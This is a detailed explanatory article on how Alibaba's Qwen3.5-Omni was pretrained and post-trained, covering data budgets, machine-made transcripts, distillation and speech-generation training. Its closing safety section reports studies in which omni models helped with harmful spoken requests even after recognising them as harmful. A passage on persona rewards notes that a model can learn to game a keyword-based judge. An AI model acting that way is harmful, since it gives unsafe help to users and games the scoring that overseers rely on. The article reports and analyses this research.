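During pretraining, a model learns from large amounts of general data, before developers teach it to hold a conversation. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* divides the Thinker's pretraining into three stages: encoder alignment, a general stage and a long-context stage.

### Adding sound to an existing model

The Qwen Team started with the trained language model and image encoder of Qwen3.5 and added AuT. The language model could already process text and images but had never received a vector from AuT.

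In the encoder alignment stage, the team froze the language model, so that its parameters did not change. It trained the two encoders separately, on pairs of audio and text or of images and text. For each encoder it first trained the adapter that connects it to the language model, and then the encoder itself. The team does not give the exact method, but for a recording and its transcript, this kind of training usually works as follows:

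1. AuT and its adapter turn the recording into vectors. The language model takes these in together with a request for a transcript.
2. The language model computes a probability *p* for each token of the correct transcript. The loss is the sum of −ln *p* over all these tokens, so a token with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 and one with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.1.
3. The training software works backward through the language model to find which changes to the adapter, or later the encoder, would reduce the loss. It makes those changes and leaves the language model alone.

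Freezing the language model protects its existing capabilities. An untrained adapter produces vectors that are meaningless as input to the model, and adjusting the model's parameters to fit them would damage those capabilities.

But a frozen language model can also harm an encoder. If the language model spells Danish badly, for example, training could push the encoder toward vectors that produce the right spelling, even if they describe the sound less accurately. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* gives this risk as the reason for dropping an earlier step, in which the team trained each encoder together with its adapter while the language model was frozen.

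In the general stage, the team trained all the parameters together on a wider range of data, in sequences of up to 32,768 tokens. In the long-context stage, it raised the limit to 262,144 tokens and increased the share of long audio and long video. The table shows how much sound fits in one sequence at each model's token rate.

| Stage | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen3.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| General | 8,192 tokens (11 minutes) | 32,768 tokens (87 minutes) |
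| Long-context | 32,768 tokens (44 minutes) | 262,144 tokens (11.7 hours) |

By the end of the general stage, Qwen3.5-Omni had not been trained to connect a question to something said three hours earlier, because no training sequence was that long. Training on long sequences from the beginning would take more compute, since full-attention layers would compare each token with up to eight times as many earlier tokens.

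The Qwen Team reports that the long-context stage brought "significant improvements" on long inputs. It does not give scores from before and after the stage, or say how many tokens the stage used.

### What "natively" means

Qwen3.5-Omni's language model came from Qwen3.5, which cannot take in sound. Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 on text, images and video. Qwen3.5-Omni was therefore not a single network that learned from text, images, sound and video together from its first step, although the team describes it as "natively pretrained in an omnimodal manner".

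The earlier training was probably also much longer. In its release post for Qwen3.5, the Qwen Team writes that its training system scaled stably to "tens of trillions of tokens", whereas the general stage of Qwen3.5-Omni used about 4 trillion. Most of the language model's knowledge therefore probably comes from training before it processed any sound.

Researchers use the word "native" in at least two ways. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, reserve it for models trained on several media from the first step. Examples are the models in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), which have 3 billion active parameters and were trained on 250 billion text tokens and 50 billion multimodal tokens. Qwen3.5-Omni is not natively omnimodal by this definition.

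*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu et al., 2026) uses a broader definition of native models. It excludes models that attach encoders to a frozen language model, but includes those in which separate encoders feed a jointly trained network. It lists Qwen3-Omni as native, and Qwen3.5-Omni should qualify too because its pretraining had the same three stages.

The team has a reasonable case for using the word "natively", but it suggests more than they did, and "jointly trained" would be clearer. The language model was frozen only during encoder alignment. In the general stage, all its parameters adapted to sound and images over trillions of tokens, which is very different from attaching a speech recognizer to a finished chatbot. Qwen3.5 had also learned from text and images together from an early point, according to its release post, so only sound was added late.

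When images are introduced could affect the model's performance as well as the label. Liew and colleagues trained models with up to 3.5 billion parameters on the same amounts of text and image data, varying when the images were introduced. Introducing images late made the models worse at predicting text, by about the same amount at every size. It made them better at predicting image captions, but this advantage was inversely proportional to the square root of the model's size, so a model 100 times as large would have a tenth of the advantage. Better caption prediction did not lead to higher scores on vision tests.

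If sound behaves like images, a model as large as Omni-Plus might have done better with sound in its training from the start, but the experiments did not include sound. Starting from Qwen3.5 also meant the team did not have to repeat that model's pretraining.

### The token budget

The two technical reports give the following amounts for the general stage, in trillions of tokens:

| Data | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen3.5-Omni | Increase |
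|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.57 | 0.92 | 1.6 times |
| Audio | 0.77 | 1.99 | 2.6 times |
| Images | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.2 times |
| Video | 0.05 | 0.14 | 2.8 times |
| Video with sound | 0.05 | 0.29 | 5.8 times |
| Sum | 2.26 | 4.29 | 1.9 times |

The team gives the totals as "approximately" 2 and 4 trillion, so it seems to have rounded both to the nearest trillion.

Audio rose from 34% of the tokens in Qwen3-Omni to 46% in Qwen3.5-Omni, while images fell from 36% to 22%. The increase in audio is even larger in hours, because each audio token now covers twice as much time. Qwen3-Omni's audio tokens could represent at most 17 million hours and Qwen3.5-Omni's at most 88 million, about five times as many.

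Video with sound grew fastest but is still less than 7% of the total. It is the only category from which the model can learn directly how sounds and moving pictures go together, such as which person in a room is speaking.

These figures measure how much data the model took in, but it probably learned to predict much less, because the Thinker outputs only text. When it trains on a recording, the loss is presumably computed on the accompanying text, such as a transcript, a translation or an answer to a question. *MiMo-Audio* (LLM-Core Xiaomi, 2025), a report on Xiaomi's speech model, describes this arrangement for the stage in which that model learns to understand speech. The Qwen Team does not disclose how much text accompanies its audio, or how the data is divided among tasks.

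#### Why a fifth of the data is plain text

Qwen3.5 could already handle text, but without more practice it would probably have become worse at it. Liew and colleagues measured this effect when they trained language models on image captions. If *R* is the share of multimodal tokens, the eventual increase in the loss on text was proportional to

*kR* / (*kR* + 1 − *R*)

The best fit to their experiments was *k* = 0.105. With half the tokens multimodal, the increase is about 10% of the formula's maximum. In Qwen3.5-Omni's general stage, 79% of the tokens are multimodal, so the formula gives an increase of about 28% of the maximum. When the researchers left out all text, the models' text abilities collapsed, and the loss rose more than the formula predicts.

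The fit comes from models with about 300 million parameters and from captions alone, so the 28% is only a rough estimate for a far larger model that also learns from sound. Still, it shows why the team would use 0.92 trillion tokens to train the model on something it could already do.

### Testing the 100 million hours

The technical report gives three totals in hours:

- Over 100 million hours of "audio-visual" data for the model as a whole
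- 40 million hours of audio for AuT
- Over 20 million hours of speech for the Talker

It does not explain how they overlap. The 100 million might include the other two, or the same recordings might appear in all three.

The Decoder reported that the model trained on "over 100 million hours of audiovisual material", but the general stage cannot have included that much video. At 22,500 tokens an hour, its 0.29 trillion tokens for video with sound would represent less than 13 million hours, even if none of them were used for pictures.

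Under Alibaba Cloud's low-resolution settings, an hour of video with sound takes about 248,000 tokens, of which only 9% are for sound and the rest are for pictures. At that rate, 0.29 trillion tokens hold about 1.2 million hours. A hundred million hours would take nearly 25 trillion tokens, almost six times the general stage's total.

The rest must therefore be mostly audio without pictures, but even with that audio included, the sum falls slightly short of the total. The table shows the hours in the general stage under different assumptions.

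| Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|
| Every token for audio and for video with sound represents sound | 101 million |
| Every audio token represents sound, and videos have low-resolution pictures | 90 million |
| The same, but the audio tokens include a transcript of every recording | 59 million |
| The same, and the model goes through every recording twice | 29 million |

The third row assumes 150 spoken words a minute, or about 12,000 text tokens an hour. All rows use the finished model's token rate.

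The first assumption cannot be true, because videos contain pictures, but it gives a number very close to the team's. Someone may have added the two token counts and divided by the rate for sound, or the match could be a coincidence.

There are other ways to reach 100 million hours. The second assumption leaves a gap of about 10 million hours, or about 250 billion audio tokens. The encoder alignment and long-context stages, whose sizes the team does not give, could easily contain that much. The gap would also close if at least a quarter of the 40 million hours for AuT were recordings that the Thinker never used. The total could even refer to the recordings the team collected before filtering.

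The claim of over 100 million hours may well be true of the whole system, but the figure doesn't measure how much video the model was trained on. The Thinker itself may have been trained on considerably less than 100 million hours of audio.

### Machine-made transcripts

The Qwen Team trained AuT on 40 million hours of audio, which it transcribed with Qwen3-ASR, its own family of speech recognition models. Machine-made transcripts like these are called pseudo-labels.

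Only a speech recognizer could realistically transcribe this much audio. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) states that the larger of its two published recognizers transcribes about 1,220 seconds of audio per second when it handles 128 recordings at once. At that speed, a hundred copies could transcribe 40 million hours in about two weeks.

Chinese, English and other languages make up AuT's data in the ratio 3.5 : 3.5 : 3. The table compares this mix with that of Qwen3-Omni's AuT, assuming the published shares refer to hours.

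| Millions of hours | AuT in Qwen3-Omni | AuT in Qwen3.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and English speech | 16 | 28 |
| Speech in other languages | 2 | 12 |
| Other audio tasks | 2 | None mentioned |
| Total | 20 | 40 |

The amount of speech in languages other than Chinese and English grew sixfold, to 12 million hours. Those hours cover more than 20 languages, so each has less than 600,000 hours on average, compared with 14 million each for Chinese and English.

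The last category may matter for which sounds AuT can represent. Qwen3-Omni's encoder also trained on tasks that require understanding audio beyond its words. Qwen3-ASR produces only a transcript and the name of the language, and it returns no text for a recording without speech. If all 40 million hours have labels of this kind, AuT's initial training didn't reward it for preserving a sigh or the sound of a smoke alarm, and it would have had to learn that later, when the team trained it with the language model. The team nevertheless describes AuT's output as a general-purpose representation of audio.

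#### Where Qwen3-ASR came from

The team developed the Qwen3-ASR recognizers from Qwen3-Omni's training method and data, then specialized them for transcription. Each combines a small Qwen3 language model with a smaller version of AuT, which was also trained on machine-made transcripts. The chain of models therefore runs from one or more unnamed recognizers to the older AuT, then to Qwen3-ASR, and then to the AuT in Qwen3.5-Omni.

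The reported amounts of training data conflict. According to the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report*, Qwen3-ASR's first two training stages were identical to those of Qwen3-Omni and used about 40 million hours of audio and 3 trillion tokens. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* gives 20 million hours and about 2 trillion tokens. The team may have expanded the data between the two projects without updating the description.

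The figure of 40 million hours appears again for Qwen3.5-Omni, possibly because the team kept much of the same audio and used Qwen3-ASR to replace the old transcripts with better ones.

After pretraining, the team trained Qwen3-ASR on a smaller set of multilingual recordings that did not overlap with the pretraining data, then used reinforcement learning on about 50,000 short recordings. The team credits the reinforcement learning with making the recognizer more reliable in noise and on difficult speech. The transcripts for the new AuT should therefore be better than those for the old one, at least in the languages Qwen3-ASR handles well.

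#### Which languages have reliable transcripts

FLEURS is a public test of sentences read aloud in many languages. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* gives average error rates for 12, 20 and 30 languages, starting with the most widely used. Subtracting each smaller group from the next larger one lets us calculate the average for the added languages.

| Languages in FLEURS | Qwen3-ASR, larger version | Whisper-large-v3 |
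|---|---|---|
| First 12 | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Next 8 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Last 10 | 24.6% | 10.8% |

In the last group, which includes Greek, Hungarian, Persian and Swedish, Qwen3-ASR makes more than twice as many mistakes as Whisper, a recognizer OpenAI released in 2023. Whisper would have been the better choice for transcribing those languages. The Qwen Team may have left most of them out of AuT's data, since "more than 20 languages" is close to the number that Qwen3-ASR handles well, or it may have used a stronger internal version of Qwen3-ASR.

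Qwen3.5-Omni accepts speech in 74 languages, not counting Chinese dialects, but Qwen3-ASR officially supports only 30 of them. The transcripts for the other 44 probably came from another source, which the team does not name.

#### How mistakes pass to the next model

A model that learns from another model's transcripts does not copy every mistake. What matters is whether the mistakes are scattered or consistent.

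Suppose the Irish name Saoirse, which many people pronounce "seer-sha", occurs 1,000 times in the recordings, and Qwen3-ASR spells it correctly 600 times and makes many different mistakes in the rest. A model trained on these transcripts learns to give "Saoirse" a probability of about 60%. If it always writes the most likely spelling, it gets the name right every time and does better than Qwen3-ASR.

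In another case, Qwen3-ASR transcribes "Saoirse" incorrectly as "searcher" 700 times and correctly 300 times. The new model learns that "searcher" is more likely and writes it every time, so it does worse than Qwen3-ASR. More audio with the same bias would only make it more confident. Consistent mistakes are most likely with rare names, strong accents and dialects, because a recognizer tends to replace an unfamiliar word with a common one that sounds similar.

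Qwen3.5-Omni clearly did not inherit all of Qwen3-ASR's mistakes. On the two parts of LibriSpeech, Omni-Plus gets 1.11% and 2.23% of words wrong, compared with 1.63% and 3.38% for the larger Qwen3-ASR model. On KeSpeech, a test of Chinese dialects, the error rate is 3.46% for Omni-Plus and 5.10% for Qwen3-ASR. But the Thinker is far larger than Qwen3-ASR and also learned from other data, so averaging out scattered mistakes explains at most part of the difference.

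The Qwen Team saw a similar effect with timing. It trained its own forced aligner on labels from the Montreal Forced Aligner, which it says contain random noise and systematic shifts. On clean, human-labeled recordings, the new model's timestamps were off by 28 milliseconds on average. The team concludes that the model smoothed out the noise. It did not test the Montreal aligner on the same recordings, so the result does not show how much of the systematic shift remained.

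Alibaba has since reduced its dependence on a single recognizer. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes an encoder that first learns from speech alone, using a method called BEST-RQ, in which it fills in hidden parts of the recording. This stage uses no transcripts, so the encoder cannot learn transcription mistakes from them.

It then learns from transcripts made by several recognizers. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes the same method and names the recognizers as Paraformer-V2, Whisper-large-v3 and SenseVoice. When the recognizers disagree, at least one must be wrong, so developers can discard the recording or take a majority vote. Neither account specifies how Alibaba handles these disagreements. The transcribed data covers mainly Chinese and English, so this method would not by itself improve the languages in which Qwen3-ASR is weakest.

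### What the team does not disclose

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* lists combinations of media in the training data, such as images with text, and video with audio and text. It does not identify any sources or kinds of source. It also omits the licenses, whether the people in the recordings consented, how the team filtered the pretraining data, how often each item appeared in training, and how much computation the training used.

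Like Qwen3.5-Omni, Xiaomi's MiMo-Audio started from a text model, represents speech at 6.25 positions a second in its main network, and was reportedly trained on over 100 million hours of data.

| | Qwen3.5-Omni | MiMo-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of source | Not disclosed | Podcasts, audiobooks, news broadcasts, interviews and conference recordings |
| Filtering | Not disclosed for pretraining | Main steps, without the thresholds |
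| Tokens | 4.29 trillion in the general stage; other stages not disclosed | 2.6 trillion, then 5 trillion |
| Tasks | Not disclosed | Four in the first stage, seven in the second |
| Batch size | Not disclosed | 16.8 million tokens |
| Individual sources and licenses | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Weights | Unpublished | Open |

Xiaomi's system separates the speakers in each recording, finds the parts that contain speech, transcribes them and estimates the sound quality. One model then scores the transcript for qualities such as how much knowledge it contains, and another describes the voice, emotion and background noise. The team uses these scores and descriptions to remove noisy or unsafe material and to choose more of the best. This account is detailed enough to build a similar system but not to reproduce the dataset.

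The extra detail makes Xiaomi's claim of over 100 million hours of audio easier to check. The second stage has 2.4 trillion audio tokens, which correspond to 107 million hours if they all represent sound, so the two figures are consistent.

Xiaomi also reports that MiMo-Audio scored close to zero on several tasks, including speech-to-speech translation, until it had trained on about 0.7 trillion tokens, then improved sharply. The Qwen Team has not published how Qwen3.5-Omni's performance changed with the amount of training data, so it is unclear whether the model needed 1.99 trillion audio tokens or would have done almost as well with half.

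A common rule of thumb estimates training computation at six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. If Omni-Plus has 17 billion active parameters, like its probable text counterpart, its general stage took about 4.4 × 10²³ operations. The same rule gives about 3.2 × 10²³ for both stages of MiMo-Audio, whose language model has 7 billion parameters. Neither estimate includes the computation used to train the text model that each system started from.

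Full disclosure of training data is easier for researchers building small models. Liew and colleagues used only named public datasets, such as FineWeb-Edu for text and ReLAION for captions, so other researchers can look up the training data. Commercial developers have reasons to disclose less, since a list of sources would help competitors and could expose the company to copyright claims.

The missing information also makes Qwen3.5-Omni's test results harder to interpret. The LibriSpeech recordings, for example, are public, and a collection of tens of millions of hours could easily include some of them. The Qwen Team does not say whether it removed test recordings from the training data. If any remained, the model's low error rate on LibriSpeech would partly reflect its training on those recordings.

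## Training the Thinker to answer and the Talker to speak

Pretraining teaches the Thinker to predict text, but a pretrained model may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training teaches it to answer. The Qwen Team post-trains the Thinker in three stages and trains the Talker in four. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes each stage in about a paragraph, with few numbers and no before-and-after scores.

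### One model from several specialists

The team first trains teacher models, each for its own domain, such as coding, agent tasks (using tools to get something done), basic reasoning, vision or audio. Each teacher goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and learns from their scores.

The teachers then generate answers in their own domains, and the team trains a single model on the combined answers. Separate teachers make sense because the domains need different scoring. For example, a computer can check a program by running it, but a description of a photo needs a judge. Training one model on everything at once could also make it worse in one domain as it improves in another. *Qwen3.8-Omni* cites less interference between domains as a reason for using the same method on the successor.

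The team writes that all the teachers started from the Qwen3.5 base model, but that model cannot take in sound. The audio teacher must have started from a version that already had AuT, most likely Qwen3.5-Omni after pretraining.

Qwen3-Omni started differently. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* describes a light round of supervised fine-tuning, followed by training to imitate stronger models. The two teacher models it names, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, handle only text.

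### Using typed answers to improve spoken ones

After stage one, the model still answered spoken questions much worse than typed ones. Stage two used questions that exist as both text and audio. One such question might be "My train leaves at 9:40 and takes an hour and 35 minutes. When do I arrive?"

1. The model receives the typed question and writes "You'll arrive at 11:15."
2. The team pairs that answer with the recording of the same question.
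3. The model receives the recording, and training raises the probability of each token in "You'll arrive at 11:15."

The method saves the cost of having people write the answers. It also suits the problem, since the model can already do the arithmetic and only needs to learn to do it from sound. But it can't make the model better at spoken questions than at typed ones, because the model also learns to repeat any mistakes it makes on the typed ones.

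Typed questions have no tone of voice, which is a more serious limit. If someone in tears says, "I'm fine. What time does the pharmacy close?", the target answer based on the typed version is "It closes at nine", and training on this pair teaches the model to ignore the crying. Typed answers can also contain tables or long lists, which are hard to follow by ear. The team does not explain how it selects the questions or whether it adapts the answers for speech.

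*Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (2026) provides a little outside evidence on whether the newer model understands speakers better. Omni-Flash scored 34.2 and the older Qwen3-Omni scored 35.7. The scores show no gain from one generation to the next, but they are weak evidence about stage two by itself because the two models differ in many ways.

### Why "on-policy distillation" is a poor name for this

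The team calls stage two on-policy distillation. Distillation means training a student model to imitate a teacher. A model's "policy" is the set of probabilities from which it picks each token, and training is on-policy when the student learns from text it has just generated.

In on-policy distillation as researchers usually define it, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores it token by token. Suppose the student hears the question about the train and writes "You'll arrive at 10:15." When it chose the hour, it gave "10" a probability of 0.6 and "11" a probability of 0.4. The teacher receives the same words up to that point, "You'll arrive at", and gives "10" a probability of 0.05 and "11" a probability of 0.95. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

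KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*v*) ln[*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)]

*p* is the student's probability for token *v*, *q* is the teacher's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. In the example, the sum is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.95) = 1.14. Training lowers this number by moving the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

The teacher also scores the tokens after the mistake. Once the student has written "10:15", the teacher might give a high score to "sorry, 11:15", so the student can learn to correct itself. Training only on finished, correct answers gives the student no practice at this.

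Qwen3-Omni's training included an on-policy distillation phase, in which the student generated the answers and the team minimized the KL divergence between its predictions and those of a larger Qwen3 teacher model. An earlier off-policy phase used answers that teacher models had generated.

Stage two of Qwen3.5-Omni, as described, is closer to that off-policy phase. The model learns from a finished answer, without any scoring of the answer it would have given to the recording. The name may refer to the use of the model's own text answers as targets, which makes student and teacher the same network. "Self-distillation from text to speech" would be clearer. The published paragraph might also omit a scoring step that was part of the procedure.

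*Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), from another Alibaba team, describes a version that fits the usual definition. A voice model receives a spoken question and generates a written answer. A text model is then given the question as text and scores that answer at every position.

| Model | Who writes the answer used in training | What the teacher provides |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni, on-policy phase | The student | Token probabilities from a larger text model |
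| Qwen3.5-Omni, stage two | The same model, from the typed question | A finished answer |
| Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime | The student, from the spoken question | Token probabilities from a text model and from a frozen copy of the student |

The frozen copy receives the original recording, which helps the student keep behavior that depends on sound. The team uses the text teacher only for tasks whose relevant information fits in a transcript. For empathy, implied meaning and background sounds, it trains separate audio specialists, which later score the main model's answers. This directly addresses the problem of the crying customer. Qwen3.5-Omni's stage-one audio teacher may have taught similar skills, but stage two, as described, includes no step to preserve them.

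### Staying consistent in long conversations

Stage three addresses three faults the team saw in multi-turn conversations: the model switched languages without being asked, changed its persona and lost track of instructions.

Suppose a hotel instructs the model to act as a receptionist named Luc, speak French and use at most two sentences per reply. Ten turns later a guest mentions an English street name, and the model replies with four sentences of English that no longer sound like Luc. Each sentence may be correct, so a test that scores each answer on its own would miss the problem.

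The team builds multi-turn conversations and trains the model on them with reinforcement learning, using rewards for "user experience objectives". It does not disclose the reward formula, how it weighs the three faults against each other, who or what does the scoring, or which learning algorithm it uses. In the hotel example, a simple program could check the language and count the sentences, but a person or another model would have to judge the persona.

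The team disclosed somewhat more about how it trained Qwen3-Omni. It used fixed rules to score tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. For other tasks, a Qwen model judged the responses, using a reference answer where one existed. The team may have used the same two kinds of reward for Qwen3.5-Omni.

Persona is especially hard to score well. If a judge rewards a pirate character for each "arr", the model will learn to overuse the word. The training for Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime avoids rewarding such keywords. It scores whole conversations for repetition, stock follow-up questions and gradual changes of persona, and separate filters catch answers that are cut off or extremely long.

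The Qwen Team believes that stages two and three helped, and cites instruction-following scores as evidence. Omni-Plus scored 52.6 on IFBench, a test of instructions with checkable requirements, while its text-only counterpart scored 51.1. Both scored 89.7 on IFEval, a similar test. However, a gain of 1.5 points on one test could have many causes, and both tests use typed questions.

### How much the model loses when it has to listen

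*Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) directly compares typed and spoken conversations. It comes from researchers at Nankai University and Alibaba, so it isn't independent of the company, but it tests Alibaba's models and their rivals under the same conditions.

The benchmark has 354 conversations in ten languages, with a total of 1,404 requirements for the answers. In one conversation, the user asks for 5 sticks of butter, changes it to 10 and then goes back to 5. The model receives the user's turns either as audio or as transcripts that keep every hesitation and correction. Its own earlier turns are fixed text, and it writes only the final answer. OpenAI's o4-mini judges that answer, and a conversation counts as a success only if the answer meets all of that conversation's requirements.

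| Model | From transcripts (%) | From speech (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Omni | 60.9 | 60.2 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.0 | 54.4 | −8.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0 | 50.0 | −6.9 |
| Doubao Seed Lite | 48.4 | 42.4 | −6.1 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni | 40.1 | 38.1 | −2.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 64.0 | 32.4 | −31.6 |

The results list the model only as "Qwen3.5 Omni", without specifying Plus or Flash. Its gap is small, with a 95% interval of about 0 to 4 points, which at first sight suggests that stage two worked.

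But the small gap partly reflects a low starting score. With transcripts, Qwen3.5 Omni met 10,348 requirements across the ten languages. With speech, it failed 1,046 of these, or 10%, and met 952 that it had failed with transcripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro also lost about 10% of its successes, and both models turned about 26% of their failures into successes. Gemini's total fell further because it had only about half as many failures to begin with. Some of the changes are probably due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on a second try.

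Qwen3-Omni is a more useful comparison. Its score fell from 29.0% to 24.4%, a larger drop from an even lower start. Those figures come from slightly different sets of conversations, but they suggest that Qwen3.5-Omni carries more of its ability over to speech than its predecessor. Stage two, the larger model, the new audio encoder and the additional training data are all plausible causes, and no published test separates their effects.

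Scores also depend on whether the speech is recorded or synthetic. The English conversations are recordings of people, and Qwen3.5 Omni scored 0.5 points higher on them from speech than from transcripts. When the researchers replaced the recordings with synthetic English speech, its score dropped from 42.9% to 38.4%. The conversations in the other nine languages use only synthetic speech, so part of the average gap may come from the artificial voices.

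The results for individual requirements show where the model has trouble. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Skill | Met from transcripts (%) | Met from speech (%) | Transcript successes kept in speech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using information from earlier turns | 55.3 | 54.7 | 81.9 |
| Following earlier instructions | 65.6 | 64.0 | 85.3 |
| Staying consistent | 72.0 | 73.0 | 91.4 |
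| Following the user's corrections | 82.3 | 81.2 | 92.1 |

The model has about as much trouble with memory and instruction-following in text as in speech. Stage two can't fix this, because it only brings spoken answers up to the level of typed ones. Stage three was meant to improve instruction-following, but the model fully succeeded in only about 45% of the spoken conversations that test whether it keeps following instructions, compared with about 73% for its successor.

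The successor has no separate stage for copying typed answers. Its training goes straight from specialist teachers to reinforcement learning, which rewards answering typed and spoken questions equally well and sounding natural in reply to speech. The rewards also cover language, persona and instructions. *Qwen3.8-Omni* still describes spoken questions as harder after the specialist-teacher stage. The benchmark suggests that the rewards closed most of the remaining gap between typed and spoken questions, although the successor's pretraining also changed.

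### Teaching the Talker to speak

The Talker's training starts with speech rather than questions and answers. In the general stage, it learns from more than 20 million hours of multilingual speech, together with the context in which the speech occurred. Some tasks include instructions about delivery, such as reading a sentence in a tired voice. The team presents this as an advance on the same stage for Qwen3-Omni, which it described as simply converting representations into speech in order.

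A collection of that size inevitably contains bad examples. If a transcript leaves out a sentence the speaker said, the Talker learns to add words that are not in its text (the team calls these hallucinations). In the next stage, the team sorts the data by quality, continues training on the better part and extends the context to 64k tokens.

The team also used Qwen3-Omni-Captioner at this stage, an open model it made by fine-tuning Qwen3-Omni on detailed descriptions of sound, but it does not explain how. Most likely the Captioner wrote descriptions of the recordings, such as "an elderly man whispering, with rain in the background", to train the Talker to follow written descriptions of a voice. It could also have flagged noisy recordings. Either way, any consistent mistakes it made could pass to the Talker, just as mistakes in the machine-made transcripts could pass to AuT.

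#### Learning from listeners' preferences

Training on recordings teaches the Talker to imitate good speech, but never shows it a bad reading marked as bad. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, uses pairs of outputs for the same input, one better than the other. The Qwen Team built such pairs in several languages from human judgments. The loss for one pair is:

*L* = −ln σ(*β*[ln(π(*y*⁺|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − ln(π(*y*⁻|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁻|*x*))])

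- *x* is everything the Talker receives, including the text and the voice prompt.
- *y*⁺ is the speech that listeners preferred and *y*⁻ is the other version, each a series of codec frames.
- π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the Talker now gives to the whole series.
- π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability from a frozen copy of the Talker, made before this stage.
- *β* sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the frozen copy.
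- σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

In the earlier example, "The fee is $4.8M", the Talker says "four point eight million dollars" in the good version and "four dollars eighty M" in the bad one. At the start, the Talker and its frozen copy are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the good version by 2 and lowers that of the bad one by 3, the loss with *β* = 0.1 falls to −ln σ(0.5) = 0.47.

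DPO is most useful for faults that are easy to hear but hard to define. If the Talker stresses the wrong word in "I didn't say *she* took it", its word error rate is still zero, but a listener would notice at once. A few thousand judgments, for example, cannot cover everything the Talker has learned, so DPO measures changes against the frozen copy. This makes the Talker less likely to lose earlier abilities as it learns from the pairs.

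#### Scoring a whole utterance

The team also uses rule-based rewards with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a reinforcement learning method that Qwen researchers published in 2025. The team does not say what the rules are. An obvious candidate would be a rule that subtracts points when a speech recognizer finds wrong or missing words in the output.

GSPO compares several of the Talker's attempts at saying the same text. If four attempts receive rewards of 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, the average is 0.85. Each attempt's advantage, *A*, is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. The two attempts with a reward of 1.0 each have an advantage of about 0.73, and the worst has −1.70. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

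The Talker usually takes several training steps on the same group of attempts, so the system has to track how far it has moved since it made them. GSPO measures this with one ratio for the whole utterance:

*s* = [π(*y*|*x*)/π_old(*y*|*x*)]^(1/|*y*|)

π_old is the Talker that produced the attempt and |*y*| is the attempt's length in tokens. The method maximizes the average of the smaller of *sA* and clip(*s*)*A* over the group, where clip keeps *s* within a narrow range around 1. Once *s* leaves that range in the direction the advantage favors, the attempt stops pushing the Talker further.

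The exponent 1/|*y*| makes short and long utterances comparable. If the Talker gives each token of a 40-token utterance a probability 2% higher than before, the probability of the whole utterance rises by a factor of 1.02⁴⁰ = 2.2. For 400 tokens, the factor is about 2,800. With the exponent, *s* is 1.02 in both cases.

An older method, GRPO, uses a separate ratio for every token. That fits speech less well, because a skipped word is a fault of the whole utterance rather than of any single frame. Ratios for single tokens are also unstable in a mixture of experts like the Talker, because a small update can send a token to different experts and change its probability sharply. GSPO's average over the utterance smooths out such jumps, so the team's claim that it makes training more stable is plausible.

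DPO and GSPO probably complement each other. Rules can catch many missing words with little effort, but earlier Alibaba research on speech synthesis found that reducing error rates too aggressively made speech less natural. Training on human preferences counters this. Of the two methods, Qwen3-Omni's Talker used only DPO.

The last stage is light fine-tuning on particular speakers, which produces fixed voices such as the custom voice in the 29-language tests.

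### What is known about safety

The main text of the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes no safety training for the Thinker or the Talker and no dedicated safety test. Alibaba may well have done both. For example, the specialist teachers could have learned to refuse dangerous requests, and stage two would then have extended those refusals from typed requests to spoken ones.

VoiceBench, a collection of tests for voice assistants, includes a safety test called AdvBench, which checks whether a model refuses openly harmful requests. The Qwen team published Qwen3-Omni's AdvBench score separately, and it was 99.3%. For Qwen3.5-Omni, the team published only the VoiceBench total, which is 93.1 for Plus. If that total is again the average of nine parts, the AdvBench score could be as low as 38%, but it is probably close to 99%, like those of the earlier models.

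Even a score of 99% is not very reassuring. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 99.2% on AdvBench but did far worse in *Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), which tested it with 2,902 harmful requests about scenes filmed from the user's point of view, as smart glasses would record them. The 7B version gave unsafe replies to 77% of the spoken requests, the 3B version to 87%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live to 46%. Han and colleagues also found that models often identified a request as harmful and helped anyway. They did not test Qwen3.5-Omni, which is much newer and could behave quite differently.

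*VoxSafeBench* (2026) compares requests whose danger is clear from the words with requests whose danger depends on the sound. Models still refused openly harmful requests when they were given as audio instead of text. When the warning sign was only in the sound, models responded safely much less often than a reference model given a transcript with the same sign written in. Models often failed to act on a sign even when they detected it. In a privacy test, GPT-4o-Audio detected other people's speech in the background in 57.5% of cases but acted on it appropriately in only 8.3%.

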